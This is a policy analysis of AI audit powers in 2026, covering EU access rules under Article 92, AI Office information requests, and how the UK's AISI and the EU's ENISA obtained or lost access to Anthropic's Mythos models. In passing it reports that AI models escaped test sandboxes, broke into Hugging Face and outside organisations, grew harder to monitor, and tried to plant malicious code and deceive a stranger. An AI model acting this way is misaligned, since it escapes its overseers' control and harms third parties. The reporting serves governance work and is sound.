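Article 92 mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left the extent of that access open to dispute. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), in force since 10 August, settles much of this. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, internal access and the infrastructure on which the developer hosts the model. Inspectors may also examine and change the system's state while they interact with it. The list is not exhaustive, and the access can include everything the developer's own employees have.

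On paper, the regulation gives the Commission white-box access, which is more than any outside evaluator is known to have had to a closed frontier model. This is close to what Apollo Research proposed, but Apollo would make the developer justify any restriction. The regulation instead requires the access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission will have to explain why it needs the weights if it only wants to reproduce an advertised test score.

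Some less dramatic provisions may matter as much. The Commission can set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of access. Without them, a developer could provide a connection too slow for the thousands of queries a good test needs. The developer must also ensure that no technical constraint seriously impedes the evaluation.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the inspectors' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The developer could use a log of the test questions to learn what the AI Office looks for and to train its next model on those questions. The next evaluation would then mostly measure that training. Switching logs off also makes it harder for the developer to notice stolen credentials or an inspector copying files. The two sides may later disagree about what the model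 did during a test, so the inspectors need to keep a careful record of their own.

Articles 91 and 92 and the regulation provide for documents, information and access to the model and its infrastructure, but they don't mention entering a developer's offices or questioning its staff. Even an AAL-1 audit would include staff interviews. The AI Office can invite a developer to a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access, but the developer has to be willing to talk. The EU may therefore find it easier to inspect a model's internal workings than to learn who decided to release it and why.

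#### Who may do the inspecting

Outside experts can work for the Commission only if they are independent of AI developers. To judge this, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission and contracts with any developer, including the one under examination, over at least the previous twelve months. Each expert declares interests and has to keep what the work reveals confidential and secure. The developer can object to an expert and give reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

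The review of an expert's past twelve months will be awkward to apply, because people who know how to evaluate frontier models have mostly learned it by working with the companies that build them, often under contract. A strict reading would leave the Commission with independent experts who had never worked with a frontier developer. The regulation treats such contracts as a factor to consider and doesn't ban them outright, which is probably the only workable approach for now. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly and find others through an open call or a procurement procedure.

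A case that ends in a fine will be slow. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the file. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine, and each formal step it takes, including a request for information, restarts that period. The total is limited to ten years, not counting time before the court. By then the model will be long obsolete, though the company may still be selling its successors.

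### The first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler writes that the office had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests showed it now expected developers to have classified their models, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

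*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests covered how developers protect their models against security threats, allow independent external testing and monitor models after release. The question about external testing is useful because, until now, anyone who wanted to know how much access evaluators get had to piece it together from what companies and evaluators chose to publish.

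Over the summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

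By early December, the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. This comes from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The legal power has produced a second round of answers after the voluntary documents fell short, but it is too early to tell whether the new answers are any better.

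The scientific panel could also prompt an evaluation of systemic risks by issuing an alert, the trigger specifically mentioned in Article 92. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

### Incidents inside a laboratory

The two companies may have a defence, because both break-ins happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* cites a similar exclusion in the article on the Act's scope. Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Office can act on something an unreleased model did in a laboratory.

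The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this broad view some support, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. But Article 55 binds developers of general-purpose models, and an unreleased research model is arguably not one under the Act's definition. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation", built around when a product reaches the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

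There are two possible ways around the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal uses of a model as equivalent to placing it on the market, including use in processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. It is doubtful that a hacking test that goes wrong fits that description. Alternatively, once a company releases a model, its duties for that model might extend back to how it was developed. The Commission could then fault the risk assessment without claiming any power over pure research. This would cover a model that escaped in July and went on sale in September, but not one that the company never released.

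Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. This would avoid part of the argument, at least for signatories like OpenAI and Anthropic. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to submit a report required under the Act on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the report was mandatory, at least one of the Act's duties already applies to accidents during testing.

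The answer affects audits beyond these two cases. If the exemption is broad, the AI Office can demand access to a model only once it is on the market, by which time the pensions ministry may already be using it. A state still drafting its own law can avoid this problem by attaching the duty to any company that has a model on the market in that state, and by extending the duty to tests of the company's unreleased models.

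### What other states have enacted

Few states have anything comparable. For their August 2026 mapping of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues had five researchers search official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July, accepting only primary texts. They counted a text as an evaluation provision if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what. They also recorded completed searches that found nothing, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

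Researchers found 136 evaluation provisions in sixteen jurisdictions. Only six, about 4%, are in binding law, and four of those six require an evaluation. Two of the four don't bind a model's developer. One is a conformity assessment that the EU's AI Office performs on systems built on general-purpose models, and the other is a Brazilian judicial resolution that requires courts to have the impact assessments of their own AI audited. The remaining two are Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act.

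Even the non-binding provisions rarely call for outside assessment. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills with binding duties on developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

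These counts include each section of a law or guideline separately, so a long guideline can score higher than a short statute. The researchers left out defence and national security, where some states may well have stronger, unpublished powers. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which they acknowledge helps the EU come out as the most complete. These limitations seem unlikely to account for a figure as low as six.

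#### Korea's Article 30

It is unclear whether Korea imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, because the mapping contradicts itself. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, but its findings list Article 30 as a binding provision that reaches the company that built the model. Both statements warrant caution because nobody on the research team had a working command of Korean, and the team relied on AI-assisted translation with further checks.

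Accounts of Korean law are more consistent about the duty to assess and manage risks, which the Framework Act and its 2026 decree impose on "AI business operators", a category that includes developers. A government looking for a precedent outside the EU can cite that duty with reasonable confidence. It is unclear whether Article 30 also obliges a developer to have its model tested, so a government should have a Korean lawyer read the article before relying on it in a negotiation.

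#### Bodies that can test but not act

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can measure a model and publish or report the result, but they can't make a company change or withdraw it. Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU, the evaluation bodies lack authority more than capability. That may slightly overstate their capability, because the study's data record the bodies' powers on paper, not their staff, budget or skills.

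### Testing by agreement

The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have set up institutes to test AI models, but do not require developers to submit to testing. The UK's AISI has no statutory mandate. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but only those that companies choose to submit. Giving it the power to compel submission would take an Act of Parliament.

Voluntary agreements have worked better than their lack of legal force suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic have given Britain's AISI inside information about their safeguards. The EU's AI Office has had the right to demand such information only since August, and its reported steps so far are written requests. AISI has probably seen more so far of how frontier models work than the AI Office has. Developers have reason to cooperate with a skilled tester that finds their mistakes and can't fine them for those mistakes.

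Voluntary access becomes a problem when the tester's findings are unwelcome. An institute that depends on invitations has to consider how its conduct will affect the next one, and a developer can grant access freely until it has something to hide. A legal power to demand audits would help even if the institute seldom used it, because a company is more likely to agree to one if it knows the state could insist.

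Japan can put some pressure on companies without a statute. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". As an example, the expert said the government had screened out telecommunications suppliers through guidance that never named its target. Such guidance may work well on Japanese firms and on foreign firms with a lot of business in Japan, but there is less reason to expect compliance from a developer in San Francisco that sells to Japanese customers over a network.

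Canada appears to be in a weaker position. It is expanding its safety institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, but the Canadian expert the researchers interviewed didn't expect a general AI law. The expert also said the country's voluntary code has little effect because major frontier developers haven't signed it. The institute is still worth having, because Ottawa will need people who know what to look for if it ever gets a legal right to inspect a model.

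### Anton Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht would regard much of this lawmaking as misdirected. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, states without frontier developers have overestimated their strength. The AI Act, the leading attempt at such a law, has faltered, with repeated delays and little political backing for a fight with frontier developers. International agreements can't bind a United States that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. The EU succeeded in setting technology rules for the world when few people outside the field were paying attention, which is no longer the case with AI.

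The charge of delay is half right. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems have been delayed, some until December 2027, but its powers over general-purpose models began on time, and the AI Office used them within a month. Leicht's argument about politics is stronger. The Commission has yet to fine a frontier developer under the Act, and asking questions carries less political risk than imposing a penalty that would anger Washington. If the Commission lets the OpenAI and Anthropic cases lapse after two such public break-ins, developers will doubt that it will use the rest of its powers.

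Schwab and colleagues discuss another argument that favours the sceptics. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. EU rules would then do little for safety elsewhere. Others reply that the measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much. The sceptics' scenario is less damaging for auditing than it first appears, because the paperwork is a large part of what an auditor wants.

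It would not automatically help an auditor in Nairobi, though. The Act requires the Commission to keep the information it collects, including trade secrets, confidential. A state outside the EU can benefit from what the Commission publishes and from any safety improvements that developers make to all versions of a model. But to see the evidence, it needs the developer's consent, an arrangement with the EU, or its own legal right to demand it.

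Leicht's objection is strongest against a small state that tries to control how foreign companies develop AI. Such a state could copy the AI Act word for word and still lack the market that makes the threat of a fine credible. A demand for information is more modest and doesn't require the developer to build anything differently. A state can also make that demand as a customer, by refusing to sign a contract without an audit, which fits Leicht's advice to concentrate on use. This would cover models used by the pensions ministry, but not those that citizens use privately.

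Schwab and colleagues think states can close many of the gaps in their domestic law without waiting for an international agreement. Kenya may show how much a smaller market can achieve this way. Its bill would impose binding duties on developers and have a regulator accredit AI auditors. If it passes, a developer that Kenya has never regulated will have to decide whether Kenyan customers are worth an audit.

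## Getting access in practice

A developer that agrees to an audit may still need its own government's permission to give auditors access to a model that is unreleased or open only to selected customers. In 2026, the EU and the United Kingdom each largely secured a developer's agreement, but the White House then obstructed access.

Both cases involve Claude Mythos, a line of Anthropic models with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic presented the first version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous to release publicly. It limited access to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, through a programme called Project Glasswing (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The model had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities, so participants could use it to look for flaws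 in their own systems before attackers found them.

### The EU and Claude Mythos

The EU was not part of the programme. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and staff from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got Mythos, if it needed it, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

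The UK's AISI has no power to compel anyone, but it already had the model and was publishing results on it while the EU was still asking for access. In May it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). No model had completed the second range before.

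OpenAI then offered the Commission access to a new model that could also find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the discussions for the company, made the offer in writing in May and said OpenAI had started contacting member states as well. About three weeks later, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

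The two sides still had to agree on terms. A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández that they needed a framework to guarantee "secure access" on the European side, and an ENISA source said nothing was confirmed (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). They had not agreed by mid-June, when a US export directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

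Constantin writes that the directive cut off ENISA, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview. ENISA had probably been promised access but never had a working account. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). By then Washington had allowed Anthropic to reopen Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but ENISA was still waiting.

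ENISA eventually got access. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5 and already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The confirmation came more than three months after Anthropic's offer and about five months after the company first presented Mythos. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before the confirmation, but ENISA did not get that version.

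An older version is still worth testing, because ENISA can learn what kinds of attack to prepare for and build tests to reuse later. But the results don't carry over to the new version, even when the update sounds minor. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%.

It is hard to say how much the wait harmed Europe. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's committee in May that the lack of access was no "doomsday", since companies were already using weaker models to find and fix their own flaws. That is a fair point about defence, but it matters less for auditing, because an auditor can't learn from a weaker model what the stronger one would do.

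Accounts differ on whether ENISA got access under the AI Act. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) places the testing under Article 55 of the Act. But Article 55 sets out the developer's duties, while Article 92 contains the power to demand access to a model. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and cited neither article. The Commission's new powers may well have made Anthropic more willing to engage, but nothing in Regnier's statement suggests that the Commission used them.

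### Executive Order 14409

The 30-day American reviews of new models are based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, shortly before the export directive. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that federal agencies look for national-security risks and that the order describes a developer's participation as voluntary. The framework was still incomplete at the end of June.

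It is doubtful how free a developer is in practice to decline a voluntary review by a government that can close its foreign markets. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the US administration's request, it would provide its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration approved. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic offered American agencies more early access and tightened its safeguards to get the export controls on its own models lifted, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from either developer.

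The American government can trade permission to export for access to the model, a form of leverage that states without frontier developers lack. As O'Brien describes it, the order concerns only the federal government's own access. The White House made a separate request when it wanted British testers to wait.

### AISI in September and October 2026

AISI was used to getting early access to Anthropic's models. In September 2025 the company said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

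On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI could still test Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but Fable blocks sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, so testing it would not show everything the underlying model could do.

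Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to include international partners. British officials worried about a wider turn to protectionism among American companies. Yet at about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so Britain had not lost access to all American frontier models.

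The apparent explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed the story the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, adding that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra could fit that policy if US agencies had finished testing the model first.

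There is a reasonable security argument for letting the American government review a model first. If a model can find thousands of unknown software flaws, each additional group of testers is another place it could leak from, and a government will want to repair its own systems first. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. If the model leaks during the American review, British defenders will be further behind than if they had been given access too.

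Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI clearly missed. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed the connection. AISI can test a public model with an ordinary account, but by then the developer can no longer fix a safeguard before customers depend on it.

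On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper stories. The gap is almost six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, and the White House may have made its request well before Politico heard of it.

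The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not oblige them to. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Access is more open than it was for the September release, but the programmes are for customers who want to use a finished model. It is unclear whether AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

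| Model | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Tested it and published results in May | Had an offer from the end of May, but no working access by 1 July |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Tested it | Had access by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before public release | Had access by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access before release | No access as of 11 September |
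| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | Reportedly covered by the White House request; the companies had not confirmed it | Unclear |
| Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Unclear | Unclear |

### What a state can offer or threaten

Useful test results are probably the best thing a state can offer a developer. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, which largely explains why it had access to Mythos months before ENISA did. But a state has to pay for a skilled team before it gets any access.

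A state can also prepare to receive a dangerous model safely. ENISA and Anthropic were still discussing secure access in June, so a government should have its isolated computers, vetted staff and rules on copying ready before it asks for access. This preparation would have saved ENISA time, though it probably would not have protected it from the export directive. Constantin observes that the directive, not merit, determined who kept access to Mythos.

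Market size helps most when developers are competing for the same customers. OpenAI wanted to be the company that helped Europe defend itself, and Anthropic made its own offer within weeks. OpenAI's offer may have prompted Anthropic's, but the AI Office's August powers were also approaching, and Anthropic may have been planning to admit ENISA anyway. A smaller state can still try this, since it takes little effort to ask two suppliers for the same access and tell each about the other request. This works less well if the pensions ministry already runs on one supplier's model, because the other's is then no substitute.

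Computing power is harder to bargain with. Developers need sites, electricity and chips, so a state with cheap electricity could ask for audit rights in return for planning permission. But few states outside the United States and China have much computing power, and neither ENISA nor AISI seems to have got its access this way.

Legal compulsion works on a developer but has little effect on its government. If the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 under Article 92 while the export directive was in force, Anthropic would have had to choose between a European fine and breaking American export rules, and it would almost certainly have followed the American rules.

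A state also needs something to offer the home government. AISI's usefulness to developers didn't stop the White House from intervening, and the published reports don't explain why the White House changed its mind. An ally's obvious request is a written agreement that names its testing body, limits how long the American review can take and guarantees the body a turn to test before public release. In return, the ally could offer to send its findings to US agencies. A later administration could still abandon the agreement, but it would have to do so openly. By contrast, no one has cited any written agreement that the British had in September.

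### Publishing unwelcome results

AISI may have lost access because it published criticism. Weeks before the release of Mythos 5.1, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, including trying to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic then left AISI out of a pre-release test for the first time. Ticong points out that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though that model had also been restricted to selected American organisations, and asks why its successor was different.

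Retaliation is possible, but other explanations fit at least as well. ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1 either, and Anthropic said that only American organisations could have it, which suggests that the decision was based on nationality. The White House request also covered OpenAI. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the testing incident while it tightened containment and monitoring, so it may have been reluctant to share a new hacking model so soon. It had publicly accepted that both its security controls and the model's behaviour contributed to the incident.

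Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart. A developer that wants to keep a critic away can blame its government, and a government can exclude a foreign tester but leave the developer to announce it. OpenAI gave AISI its strongest model at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic may have had some choice.

AISI's record is fairly good evidence that a voluntary tester can publish criticism. It reported that a model from one of its closest partners had tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code, a finding no company would want publicized. Its May results are weaker evidence, because they showed that Mythos was very good at hacking, which Anthropic had been saying since April. Regaining access also didn't seem to make ministers more timid. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was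 preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation when the reversal became public.

None of these publications was the kind most likely to make a developer withdraw an auditor's access, such as a pre-launch report that a model's safeguards were too weak for release. Self-censorship would also be hard to detect, because it would consist of softer wording and tests that nobody proposed. The government's public response in September is a small sign of the pressure. While officials complained anonymously to the Financial Times about the missing model, the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and mentioned its test of OpenAI's model instead.

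A state can reduce this pressure without a new statute. Before testing starts, it can get the developer to agree that the state may publish its findings and that the developer may only check facts and remove details that would help an attacker. It can also publish a short record for every major release, listing what its testers asked for, what they received and when. If a model is missing from the record, a ministry about to buy it will know that the government's experts haven't seen it.

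## Staffing an audit body and sharing the work

A government gains little from a right to inspect a model if it employs nobody who can inspect it. AISI and ENISA could use Mythos because they already had cybersecurity specialists. Many states have no comparable team, and a country of five million people may never have one that covers every subject. Such a state has to decide which work to do itself, which to buy and which to get from its allies.

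### What an audit body needs

Evaluation engineers do most of the daily work. They write the code that puts thousands of questions to a model, choose the settings, and find out whether a bad score comes from the model or from a bug in the test. They also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of state testing bodies, warns that poor elicitation can lead testers to badly misjudge a model's abilities. The software costs little, since AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are open-source and come with many public benchmarks installed.

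Engineers usually can't tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, or whether a draft letter misstates pension law. The audit body therefore needs specialists in cybersecurity, biology, law and local languages, many of whom it could borrow part-time. Language work takes longer than it sounds. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Dias describes how evaluators adapted a standard bias test for India. They checked the question templates by hand, hired people to confirm that the templates made sense locally, and produced versions in seven Indian languages. They also had to develop new metrics before testing.

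Legal staff negotiate access and the right to publish, and deal with conflicts between two countries' laws. Dias points out that an American privacy statute stops companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless the two countries have a suitable treaty or agreement. This rule could prevent an auditor from reading a developer's logs of real conversations.

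Computing costs vary widely. According to Dias, HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, cost about $38,000 in access fees for closed models and an estimated 19,500 hours of chip time for open ones. Dias puts the minimum for testing a medium-sized or large model at four to eight high-end chips, but a very large one can need dozens. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's view that cheap tests can underestimate how well a model hacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

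However, more chips won't make up for a lack of people. Adan and colleagues describe a study of AI for reading fetal ultrasound scans in which hospitals in five African countries supplied the images and a team in Barcelona did the analysis. The hospitals lacked the expertise and authority to run the evaluation themselves. Hardware was not the obstacle, since the whole study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card.

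The body also needs test questions that no developer has trained a model on. The NAAIMES guide recommends keeping questions or answers private. When the developer hosts the model, this requires a contract that limits what the developer may log and keep. For models too dangerous to release, the body needs isolated computers and vetted staff as well.

### What existing bodies spend

| Body | Funding | What the figure covers |
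|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66 million, about $88 million | One financial year |
| CAISI (US) | $82 million | Allocated in 2025 |
| AI Office (EU) | $51 million | Allocated in 2025 |
| Canada's institute | $36.5 million | Allocated in 2025 |
| Brazil | about $7 million | Initial allocation for AI trust and safety |
| India | about $2 million | Initial allocation for AI trust and safety |

The AI Security Institute publishes the British figure, and Dias collected the others. The figures are better for judging orders of magnitude than for ranking countries, because a sum allocated in one year can cover several years. Dias lists the British figure as $65 million, probably because someone read pounds as dollars.

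AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost twice AISI's present annual budget, so the cost of staying at the front of this field seems to be rising.

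The AI Office has a larger task and appears to have fewer people for it. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites an estimate by the think tank Pour Demain that the office needs at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That seems modest, because AISI already has over 100 technical staff and doesn't have to enforce anything, while the AI Office must also write formal requests, hear companies' objections and defend its fines in court. The office also needs the staff before 2030, because possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic are already in preparation.

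Smaller institutes rely partly on other organizations' resources. Australia used researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, for an international test described in the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computing power.

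### Building a state evaluator

A state evaluator works for the public and can combine its tests with secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. Its permanent staff also retain what they learn, so they can compare this year's model with last year's. If a government instead hires a consultancy for three months, most of that knowledge leaves with the consultants.

Finding the right people is difficult. AISI pays less than private companies, yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. It offers early access to the best models and plenty of computing power, which a small country can't easily match.

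Many of the best candidates come from the companies they will be testing. AISI's chief scientist and its research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A rule against hiring such people would make AISI much worse at its job. Staff leaving to join the companies is at least as worrying, because a tester who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to be lenient with it.

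Developers can also supply the government that examines them. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of model credits to a new British biosecurity programme, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The programme is separate from AISI, but the credits are worth about three times AISI's annual budget. Ministers who depend on that much support may be less willing to challenge the companies providing it.

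AISI also sits inside the ministry responsible for attracting AI investment to Britain. It has published embarrassing findings about Mythos, which suggests that none of this has silenced it. A government setting up a new evaluator could still reduce the risk by placing it under a national audit office or similar body and barring staff from testing a former employer for a year or two.

### Licensing or hiring private auditors

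Private auditors can grow faster than a government department and can serve several countries at once. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of for-profit and nonprofit auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise or adapt quickly enough. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models and would benefit from such a market, but the shortage of expertise they describe is real.

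The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, names "independent verification organizations" as evaluators. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, argues for spreading it to other countries in *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026). Fathom commissioned more than 50 interviews in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and Britain to find out what makes a country ready for the model. For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest using existing bodies, with AISI helping to set the requirements for auditing firms and the national accreditation service certifying the firms that meet them.

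If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a harsh auditor may lose the next contract to a milder one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation.

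These rules are sensible, but they leave the developer as the auditor's customer. It would be better for developers to pay a levy to the state, which would then choose and pay the auditor. A country with a large market could impose this levy, while one with a small market could pay for an audit from its own purchasing budget, perhaps together with neighbours that use the same model.

An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on a developer for tools. Masakhane, an African research community, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in African languages with the help of free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues note that the terms for renewing those credits are unclear. Nothing suggests that OpenAI influenced the results, but an evaluator in that position can't count on repeating the test when the next model comes out.

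Private testers are probably most useful to a small state for checking particular services. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers from nine places. Dias reports that the pilot showed how much a test depends on its setting, since an error rate that is fine for a customer-service chatbot may be unacceptable in a clinic. A pensions ministry could hire a tester on similar terms and would need only ordinary access from the developer.

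### Using another state's results

The cheapest option is to read the assessments a better-equipped ally publishes, such as the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3. A small state gets the work of specialists it could never hire, and the developer has to give access to one fewer team.

An ally that shares its audit results still chooses what to test. AISI concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and has little reason to check whether a model misquotes another country's pension law. The ally may also keep the most important findings secret, or lose its own access to a model, as Britain briefly did in the autumn. An American assessment cannot settle whether an American model serves the US government's interests. A state that relies entirely on another's results depends on that government instead of on the developer, which may still be an improvement if the government is friendly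 and publishes its methods.

### The international network and its joint tests

States have tried to share the work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name in late 2025, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

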